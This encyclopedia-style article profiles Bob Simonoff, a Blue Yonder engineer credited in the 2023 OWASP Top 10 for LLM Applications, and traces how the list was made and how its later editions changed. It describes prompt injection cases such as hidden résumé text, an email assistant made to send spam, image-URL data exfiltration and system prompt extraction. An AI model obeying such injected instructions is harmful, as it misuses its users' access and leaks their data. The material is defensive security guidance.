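# Bob Simonoff: Blue Yonder engineer and early contributor to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

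## What the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is and how it was made

Bob Simonoff is a software engineer at Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company. He is one of the people credited in the 2023 OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in software built on large language models. That credit is a large part of the limited public record on him, and its significance depends on what the list is and how the volunteers who made it divided the work.

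OWASP, the Open Worldwide (formerly Web) Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, all of it free and open to everyone. It came online on December 1, 2001 and became a US charity on April 21, 2004, according to its *About The Open Web Application Security Project*. Its best-known publication is the original Top 10, a short list of the most serious flaws in web applications, written so that ordinary developers could use it. OWASP announced the list in a press release in early 2003, though some people close to the foundation date it to 2001.

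The list for LLM applications follows the same pattern. Each of its ten entries has a description, common examples of the flaw, ways to prevent or limit it, a few attack scenarios and links to further reading. In the project's repository, OWASP presents the list as an awareness document that serves as a starting point for developers and security staff who are new to the subject and as a reference for more experienced readers. Its license lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they give credit and share the result on the same terms.

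### Why a flaw in an LLM application is different

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. In The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, Wilson, who started the list, compared an LLM to a phone's autocorrect because both predict the next word, though an LLM does so on a vastly bigger scale. An LLM application is software that sends input to such a model and uses its output, often with access to data and tools. Examples include a shop's chatbot that can look up orders and an assistant that summarizes the morning's email.

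Such an application usually builds its prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any material the request calls for, such as a web page or a file. Problems arise because all of this reaches the model as text.

Ordinary web software has a related problem when a site pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command where a name should go can get the database to run it. Developers have long known how to prevent this. They send the database a fixed command with blanks and send the visitor's text separately, so the text can only fill a blank and is never run as a command. In ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*, Wilson noted that injection attacks had topped the classic list for many years and that security people would recognize the general idea in language models.

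The same cure does not work for language models, however. They "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other", as OWASP (2023) put it in version 1.1 of the list, and they treat both as if the user had supplied them. In a scenario from version 0.9 (OWASP, 2023), a recruiting firm has a model review résumés. An applicant submits a PDF with a line telling the model to recommend the candidate for any job, written in size-one type the same color as the background. The recruiter cannot see the line, but the model reads it and follows it, whatever the applicant's qualifications.

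This is prompt injection, in which input makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect here because the instructions are in material that the model reads. The firm's software may contain no bug in the usual sense, and the attack is a sentence of plain English. OWASP concluded that no foolproof prevention exists within the model. Developers can label untrusted text to give the model some indication of its source, but most of OWASP's advice concerns the software around the model. OWASP recommends giving the model the least access it needs, requiring a person to approve actions such as sending or deleting email, and treating the model as an untrusted user.

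Chris Romeo of the investment and advisory firm Kerr Ventures described a second difference to ReversingLabs. A traditional web application follows a series of instructions, and repeating an interaction gives the same result. Adding a language model makes many more paths possible. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for conventional code.

Much of the list covers flaws that also affect web applications, such as data leaks and weak access controls, and OWASP acknowledges the overlap with its other lists. The stated aim was to explain how known flaws behave differently in applications that use a language model, and how developers should adapt the usual remedies.

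### From a weekend draft to a working group

Wilson was chief product officer at Contrast Security, which makes application security tools, and had come to security late, after a career in enterprise software that began on the Java team at Sun Microsystems. In the spring of 2023, Wilson looked for research on the security of language models and found plenty on AI in general but very little organized work on LLMs. According to a chapter of Wilson's later book, O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson collected the existing papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarize them. Wilson then gave it a few examples from the web Top 10 and asked for a draft list for LLMs in a similar format.

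Wilson showed the draft to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP and author of the first Top 10, who was chief technology officer at Contrast, where Wilson also worked. He asked whether the list looked novel and worth pursuing, but did not tell Williams that ChatGPT had written most of it. Wilson recalled on The Application Security Podcast that Williams thought it was better than the usual first attempt at a Top 10 and suggested submitting it to OWASP as a project. On the podcast, recorded in the second week of the project's schedule, Wilson said only that he had written the list "just for fun"; ChatGPT's part in it appears in the book. Wilson made this first version alone over one weekend, and OWASP approved the project in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*.

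Wilson had expected only 10 or 15 people to care about the project. Within a couple of weeks of its announcement on LinkedIn, 260 had joined the working group, and 170 of them attended a kickoff video call. The group gave itself eight weeks to produce a first official version. That was very fast for OWASP, but the technology would have changed by the following year. Wilson wanted to move quickly because companies were already rushing LLM features to market with no foundational guidance on how to do it safely.

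About half of the headings in the machine-written draft survived, and probably rather less of the text. When OWASP (2023) announced version 0.5, five weeks after launching the project, it described the original as a "straw man" and reported that the group had kept and improved half of its entries and replaced the others. Prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning clearly carry over. The fifth surviving entry is presumably insufficient access controls, which seems to have become an entry on permission issues. The dropped headings include inadequate AI alignment and improper error handling.

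### How the group chose and edited the entries

The members brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats according to OWASP, or over 45 according to Infosecurity Magazine. At least some of these proposals had individual authors. For example, version 0.5, released by OWASP (2023), links to a write-up on insecure plugins filed in the project's repository under the name of John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. Several rounds of voting then cut the proposals down to ten. Each of the ten had a sub-team that revised its examples, prevention advice and scenarios, then put the result out for public review. By version 0.9, each sub-team had at least 12 experts.

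The list is ordered by how critical the team judged each risk to be. Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team had weighed how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant to the way people use these tools. Prompt injection came first because it arises with any model, however people use it. Insecure plugin design ranks lower because it affects only applications with plugins.

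These criteria are sensible, but they rest on expert opinion. OWASP's other lists draw on data from real breaches, and Wilson said in mid-2023 that later editions of the LLM list should rely more on such data. When OWASP (2026) released the 2026 edition, its community had more than 30,000 members. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described that edition as the first to check the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. The 2023 ranking is best read as the opinion of a large group of informed people at a time when few LLM applications had been running for long.

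The group grew quickly over the five versions of 2023:

| Version | Date | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Spring 2023 | Wilson alone |
| 0.5 | July 1, 2023 | Over 370 members, more than 100 of them active |
| 0.9 | July 2023, exact day not given | Over 440 members, over 125 active |
| 1.0 | August 1, 2023 | Over 400 members, over 100 active |
| 1.1 | October 16, 2023 | Nearly 500 experts, over 125 active |

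The dip at version 1.0 is only due to rounding, since that row comes from Infosecurity Magazine and the rows before and after it come from OWASP.

OWASP called version 0.9 its release candidate, the last call for comments. The group merged two entries from version 0.5, which made room for a risk that had narrowly missed the earlier list. Judging by the headings, the merged entries must be permission issues and insecure plugins, and the new one must be model theft. In version 0.5, the entry on prompt injection had recommended filtering out malicious input. Version 0.9 dropped that recommendation, stated that no fully reliable defense existed inside the model, and listed controls to put outside it. This was an improvement because a developer who trusts a filter may give the model more access than is safe.

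Version 1.0 is dated August 1, 2023 (OWASP, 2023), so the group came close to its eight-week target. It kept the ten headings of version 0.9 in the same order. The US Department of Health and Human Services had already referred to version 0.5 in a July advisory on AI and cybersecurity in health care.

Version 1.1, in which Simonoff's name appears, followed on October 16, 2023. Ads Dawson of Cohere, a company that builds language models, led the work. Community members made 35 suggestions and the team addressed all of them, according to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update*. Some concerned grammar and readability, while others led the team to update examples, tighten definitions and separate risks that readers might confuse. For example, versions 0.5 and 0.9 defined insecure output handling, in which an application passes on a model's output without checking it, as a type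 of prompt injection. In version 1.1 it has its own definition and a paragraph on how it differs from overreliance. The team also added the project's first diagram of a typical LLM application, which shows where each of the ten risks arises.

### Who did what

The 2023 documents are much clearer about the process than about who did what. Wilson signed them as project lead. Dawson had two titles in version 1.1, release lead and "Vulnerability Entries Lead", and the second suggests he was responsible for the entries as a whole. The rest of the credits are a list of names, most with an employer. The core team's names are in blue, but the credits don't list their duties or connect anyone to a particular entry or sub-team. Infosecurity Magazine counted 15 core members at the time of version 1.0.

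The group had nearly 500 people, about a quarter of them active contributors, and the credits in version 1.1 list just under 100 names. Being credited therefore set a person apart from most of those who signed up, but it is weaker evidence of how much that person wrote. The project ran mainly on a Slack channel and a wiki, where OWASP invited contributors to add themselves to a page of participants. That page is separate from the published credits, and it is not clear how much the credits drew on it.

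OWASP has since written down its roles in *Project Governance*. A core management team runs the project day to day, reviews contributions, takes part in planning and votes on new team members and initiatives, but its members have no significant authority over anyone else. The role closest to an entry lead is the initiative lead, who sets the goals for one piece of work, coordinates the people on it and reports on progress. Contributors add something concrete and substantial. They need no particular skills, go through no selection and don't have to commit a set amount of time. Reviewers mainly give feedback. OWASP has committed to listing both contributors and reviewers in the work they helped with.

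These definitions come from a later and much larger organization, so a core member in the summer of 2023 may have done more or less than they describe. The project was already becoming more formal by April 2024, when OWASP (2024) set out the plan for the next edition. The plan replaced the eight-week sprint with a schedule of almost six months, with separate votes on the existing entries, new proposals and the final ranking. OWASP also introduced a core team for the update, this time giving each member a title, either a lead role or "Expert".

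## Bob Simonoff's career and part in the list

The strongest evidence about Simonoff comes from OWASP, which credited Simonoff and named an employer in two versions of the 2023 list. Most other career details come from one short, undated profile.

### The OWASP credits

OWASP lists Simonoff as working for Blue Yonder in both version 1.0 of the list, from August 1, 2023, and version 1.1, from that October. It updated at least some employers between the two versions, so Blue Yonder was probably still correct in October. For example, it changed the security researcher Rich Harang's listing from the volunteer group AI Village to the chipmaker NVIDIA.

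The credits of version 0.9, from July, do not include Simonoff. This is weak evidence that Simonoff had not yet joined, because OWASP credited only 78 people in that version but counted more than 125 active contributors. Version 1.0 credits the same 78 people and adds only Simonoff. Simonoff may have joined in July, or OWASP may have corrected an omission.

| Version | People credited | Apparent size of the core team | Simonoff |
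|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (July 2023) | 78 | 14 | Not listed |
| 1.0 (August 2023) | 79 | 15, according to Infosecurity Magazine | Listed, Blue Yonder |
| 1.1 (October 2023) | 96 | 22 | Listed, Blue Yonder, apparently core team |

In the text of the version 1.1 PDF, 22 names, including Simonoff's, appear in groups separate from the main alphabetical list. Wilson, Dawson and Sotiropoulos are also in these groups, and other evidence clearly shows that they had senior roles in the project. The 22 are therefore very probably the core team members, whose names are in blue, which would put Simonoff on the team by October.

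Simonoff may already have been a core member in August. Version 0.9 has 14 names grouped in the same way. Adding Simonoff, the only new name in version 1.0, would bring the total to the 15 core members that Infosecurity Magazine counted. The match could be a coincidence, since OWASP might have promoted someone else or the magazine might have left Wilson out of its count.

By October the core team made up almost a quarter of the people credited. Membership suggests more involvement than an ordinary credit, but it was not limited to a few leaders.

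### What the credits show about authorship

A core team credit doesn't show what Simonoff wrote. The ten sub-teams behind version 0.9 had at least 120 places, but the credits list only 78 people, so some people must have served on several sub-teams or gone uncredited. Simonoff could have worked on one entry, on several, or mainly on reviewing and coordination.

The record is clearer for some others in what appears to be the core team. Sotiropoulos's name is on an early proposal about insecure plugins. Sandy Dunn wrote the first draft of a later guide from the same project, *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (Dunn, 2024), according to the revision history near its front, which dates that draft to November 1, 2023 and credits later versions to Dunn and the team. The credits for the Top 10 include no comparable history, so there is no good basis for attributing a particular passage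 or recommendation to Simonoff.

### Blue Yonder and earlier work

Simonoff is a Senior Principal Software Engineer and Fellow at Blue Yonder, according to *Bob Simonoff*, a profile on The Org, a website that publishes company organization charts. At software companies, "Fellow" is usually one of the highest ranks on the technical rather than the management track. The profile describes Simonoff as a specialist in large language models. It must date from 2023 or later because it mentions the OWASP list, but it doesn't include the dates when Simonoff joined Blue Yonder or received either title.

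Blue Yonder, founded in 1985, sells software to retailers, manufacturers and logistics companies. Its products cover the movement of goods from planning through delivery and returns, according to the company's description in NRF's *Blue Yonder, Inc*, a listing for a retail trade show. Customers use the software to forecast demand and manage inventory, transport and capacity. The company calls its platform "AI-driven" and says it connects many businesses in one network.

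This background differs from that of several other people on the list. Wilson worked for a company that sells security tools, and two other apparent core members were at HackerOne, which runs programs that pay researchers for finding flaws. Blue Yonder is more like the list's intended readers, who build applications and have to secure them. It also has an interest in preventing leaks, because its network carries data from many businesses. But the credits and the profile don't connect Simonoff's OWASP work to a Blue Yonder product, or show whether he did it as part of his job or in his spare time.

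According to The Org's profile, Simonoff earlier taught graduate courses at Johns Hopkins University and "contributed to significant advancements in AI at IBM". The profile also lists leadership roles in building large online software services and in improving how big corporations use their data. It gives no dates, course titles or project names. The IBM claim is especially hard to assess because IBM has worked on many kinds of AI over several decades, and the profile doesn't specify which kind.

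The profile and OWASP's credits list the same employer and project, so they almost certainly refer to the same person. This makes the rest of the profile somewhat more credible, but its tone is promotional, and the teaching and IBM work are plausible but not established in any detail.

The Org also calls Simonoff a "founding contributor" to the list. This is fair, since OWASP credited Simonoff in the first official version, but it doesn't mean that Simonoff started the project. The profile mentions prompt injection and data leakage as risks that Simonoff's work helped to address. These are probably examples of what the list covers, since the profile doesn't credit Simonoff with writing either entry.

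### After the 2023 list

Simonoff's 2023 credits don't show that he worked on later editions. Harang, who was also on what appears to have been the core team in 2023, did not contribute to the next edition, which OWASP (2024) released in November 2024. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, Harang regretted not having tried to improve it.

Simonoff was not among the eight people listed on OWASP's *Core Team Member* page in December 2026. Wilson wasn't listed either, so the page looks incomplete and is poor evidence that Simonoff has left the project. Basic web searches for "Bob Simonoff" find no talks, articles or interviews, though they could miss work published under "Robert Simonoff".

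## The risks in the 2023 list and how they have held up

Version 1.1 of the list, from October 2023, names ten risks:

1. **Prompt injection:** input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.
2. **Insecure output handling:** the application passes the model's output to other software without checking it.
3. **Training data poisoning:** someone tampers with the data used to train the model.
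4. **Model denial of service:** an attacker gives the model so much work that the service slows down or its costs soar.
5. **Supply chain vulnerabilities:** outside software, models or datasets bring flaws with them.
6. **Sensitive information disclosure:** the model's output reveals private or confidential data.
7. **Insecure plugin design:** plugins, the add-ons that let a model use other software, accept unchecked input or have weak access controls.
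8. **Excessive agency:** the application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.
9. **Overreliance:** people or systems trust the model's output without checking it.
10. **Model theft:** an attacker steals or copies a company's private model.

OWASP presents the text as the collective work of an international team, so no entry can be treated as Simonoff's own view. Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency deserve the most attention because they are the top three risks in the 2026 edition and a single attack can involve all three.

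### Prompt injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker tells a customer-support chatbot to forget its earlier instructions, search private data and exploit flaws in the software behind it to send email. In an indirect injection, such as the résumé with hidden text, the model acts with the victim's access. OWASP calls such a model a "confused deputy", a term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate access.

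An indirect injection can do harm even if the model has no plugins and only produces text. In another scenario, a user asks for a summary of a web page. The page contains instructions for the model to include an image in its answer and put a summary of the user's conversation in the image's web address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the private summary, to the attacker's server.

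### Sensitive information disclosure

An LLM application can reveal confidential data even when no one is attacking it. OWASP gives three common causes: the application filters the model's answers poorly, the model has memorized sensitive data from its training, or the model misinterprets something. In one scenario, a user asks an innocent question and receives another user's data. In another, a user writes prompts that get past the application's filters and extract personal information about other people.

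Memorization is the least familiar of these causes. A database can check who is asking before it returns a record, but a model has no comparable check on what it learned in training. OWASP therefore advises developers to remove user data before training. It also warns against training a model on material restricted to the most privileged users if less privileged users will query that model.

Suppose a company trains a model on its personnel files so that managers can ask about salaries, and then gives the model to all its staff. Nothing inside the model reliably stops other employees from seeing the salaries. It would be safer to leave the files in a database and have the application fetch only the records each user is allowed to see.

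A developer could also use the system prompt to tell the model what to withhold. OWASP says this gives some protection, but the model may not always follow the instruction, and a prompt injection can override it.

### Excessive agency and the email assistant

The entry on excessive agency concerns what a model can do once something has gone wrong. The original cause might be a prompt injection, a made-up fact, a badly written prompt or simply a weak model. OWASP traces the resulting damage to three kinds of excess:

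- **Functionality:** a developer wants the model to read documents but chooses a plugin that can also change and delete them.
- **Permissions:** a plugin meant to read one user's files logs in with an account that can open everyone's.
- **Autonomy:** an application deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

The entry's one attack scenario involves all three. A developer gives a personal assistant access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarize incoming mail. The task only requires reading, but the plugin the developer chose can also send messages. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the model. When the assistant reads the email to summarize it, the model follows the instructions and uses the plugin to send spam from the user's address.

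OWASP offers three remedies, and each one breaks the attack at a different point.

A plugin that can only read mail gives the model no send function to call. The model may still try to obey the attacker, but the application cannot carry out the order.

With a read-only permission, the plugin can keep its send function. The user's mail service issues the assistant a login that only allows reading, and rejects any message the plugin tries to send. Because this check happens outside the application, it protects the user even if the developer has misjudged what the plugin can do.

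The last remedy is to have the user review every message and press "send". The model can still write the spam, but the message stays in the drafts until the user approves it. This is the only one of the three remedies that suits an assistant meant to write email, but it is also the weakest, because it relies on the user's attention. OWASP warns elsewhere in the list that a compromised model may hide or alter information before the user sees it. An approval screen should therefore show the actual message and recipients, not the model's description of them.

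These remedies keep the model from sending mail for an attacker, but they don't stop the injection itself. The model still reads the attacker's message and may still produce a false summary. It could also leak the mailbox's contents through an image address, as in the web page scenario.

Rate limiting, which caps how many messages the assistant can send in a given period, does less. OWASP lists it among the measures that limit damage but do not prevent excessive agency. With a cap of ten messages an hour, the attacker sends ten pieces of spam in the first hour instead of thousands, and the user or the mail provider has longer to notice. If the attacker wants a single confidential document, one message is enough, so the cap makes no difference.

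### What the 2025 edition changed

The next edition, which OWASP released in November 2024 and dated 2025, added two entries. One of them, system prompt leakage, covers attackers who extract the developer's standing instructions. Many developers had assumed these were secret, but incidents had shown otherwise. Version 1.1 already had a scenario under prompt injection in which an attacker asks a model to repeat its system prompt.

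The other addition, on vectors and embeddings, covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The search often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. OWASP said retrieval-augmented generation had become a core practice and that the community had asked for guidance on it.

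OWASP also expanded two existing entries. Denial of service became unbounded consumption, which covers unexpected costs as well as slow or failed service. OWASP expanded excessive agency because developers were building more agents, applications in which the model chooses and carries out steps with less human supervision. That entry moved from eighth place to sixth.

Insecure plugin design and model theft lost their separate entries, but both subjects remain in the list. Excessive agency already covered plugins with too much power, and the 2026 entry on unbounded consumption includes attackers who clone a model by querying it repeatedly.

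### The 2026 edition and its incident data

OWASP (2026) dates the current edition August 3, 2026. The table gives its order. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a company that sells application security tools, lists this order along with each entry's change in position since 2025. The 2023 column shows the closest matching entry in version 1.1.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
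| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4, as model denial of service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9, as overreliance |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | None |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | None |
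| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 2, as insecure output handling |

Eight of the ten risks from 2023 survive in some form, though only prompt injection has kept its place throughout. Output handling has fallen the furthest, from second to tenth. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that its latest drop was due to the other risks becoming more urgent, and that output handling had not become safe. According to Invicti, the entry now also covers programs that automatically load outside links in a model's answer, the weakness behind the image attack in the 2023 list.

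To check the community's vote, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, Wilson told ReversingLabs. It then built classifiers, programs that sort the records into categories. They identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort, and the project set aside the rest, about 14%. The community vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one-quarter. Invicti, which quotes the 2026 document at length, gives the same counts and weights. OWASP's own announcement mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents".

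The data's quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a few places. For example, a risk that came ninth in the vote and first in the data would have a weighted average rank of 7. The project can't have used exactly this method, though. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten in the data, so it would average 3.5 at best. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and data fully agree, would average about 2 and take first place. Perhaps the project combined scores instead of ranks, so that a big lead in the vote counted for more than a narrow one.

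### Why prompt injection is still first

OWASP acknowledges in the 2026 document that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. On this view, the risk would be much more visible if companies stopped putting money and effort into defense.

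This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the risk were smaller than experts believe. To tell which explanation is right, OWASP would need other evidence, such as how often attacks succeed in tests or against poorly defended applications.

The count might also be too low because a company that finds and fixes an injection flaw in its own chatbot may have no reason to publish a record of it.

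The other is misclassification. Prompt injection is a way into a system, but incident reports often describe the result. A classifier could reasonably file the email attack under prompt injection because of how it began, or under excessive agency because the assistant could send mail. If the attacker had stolen a document, sensitive information disclosure would fit too. If the classifiers tend to go by results, they would undercount prompt injection and overcount the other two, even if they read every report correctly.

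The better argument for ranking prompt injection first is that the underlying weakness remains. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the community first thought of prompt injection as something like the database attacks on ordinary web software, which developers can largely avoid with enough care. He now considers it unavoidable. Models are getting better at resisting manipulation, but Wilson thinks attackers are improving faster.

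The consequences have also grown as applications have become able to do more. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, describes a new example in the prompt injection entry. An attacker writes instructions into a support ticket or feedback form, which almost anyone can submit. An employee's model reads the text and follows the instructions with the employee's access, copying out private code or database contents that the attacker could not reach directly.

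### Why excessive agency rose to third

Excessive agency rose mainly because applications changed. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a maker of password and access-management software, told ReversingLabs that most early LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or tools that performed one step. By 2026, agents that had lasting memory, could access files and could carry out long tasks had become the norm, so the same mistake by a model can do far more damage.

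The incident data supported the higher position. In OWASP's announcement, Bargury called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the incident data agree most clearly. Bargury's company sells security for AI agents and so benefits from concern about them, but Invicti, which doesn't specialize in agents, also reports that the two agree closely. NTT Data Intellilink adds that OWASP made no special additions to the entry's text, and concludes that a risk people had already foreseen was now occurring in practice. The earlier lists deserve credit for describing the problem before agents were common.

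Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. Maccherone argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and fix its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. An agent also behaves differently on every run, so no one can inspect and approve all of its behavior in advance. Maccherone would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

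This is a reasonable objection to blanket restrictions on an agent that maintains other software. It hardly applies to cases like the email assistant, which loses nothing useful when the developer removes its ability to send mail. OWASP's definition also covers only agency beyond what the task needs. The hard cases are agents whose tasks require broad access, and quick detection matters more for them.

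### Expert judgment against incident counts

ReversingLabs reported that the project leaders gave the vote more weight because they see the list as a consensus product, and because one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. Experts can also consider attacks that never become public and products too new to have a record. The 2023 group had to rely on expert judgment because, according to Wilson, the risks were then purely theoretical.

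But experts can also share a blind spot, and misinformation seems to be one. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list according to Invicti. Without the data, it would probably have stayed near the bottom. Invicti suggests that many teams still picture a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, but when an agent acts on the answer, a false statement can become a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer loses three hours.

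A raw count of incidents gives that engineer's lost afternoon the same weight as the theft of an entire database. It also depends on who reports incidents and why. People can easily recognize and publicize a chatbot's false answer, while a company may not disclose a successful attack. This difference in reporting could explain some of the gap on misinformation.

It therefore makes sense for now to use the data as a check, with less than half the weight in the ranking. A fixed weight of one-quarter is harder to defend, because the data is probably better for some risks than for others. For developers, the exact order matters less than whether a risk applies to their application. For example, a company whose chatbot has no tools can worry less about excessive agency.

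### How the 2023 advice compares with today's

The advice has changed less than the ranking. Version 1.1 said in 2023 that no foolproof defense existed inside the model, and recommended limiting the model's access. The 2026 document tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs, however, that this was a shift from the previous edition, which still left some hope that a model could resist being fooled.

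Wilson's four current recommendations each have a close counterpart in the 2023 entry on excessive agency, too. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, lists them as read-only tools, requests that carry only the user's permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other software, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

The main difference is how much a person must approve. Version 1.1 advised developers to have a person approve every action before the application takes it. That works for an assistant that drafts a few emails a day but is impractical for a modern agent, which can turn one request into hundreds of operations, as Eilon Cohen of the AI security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs. Developers now have to decide which actions are serious enough to need a person's approval and rely on restricted permissions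 for the rest.
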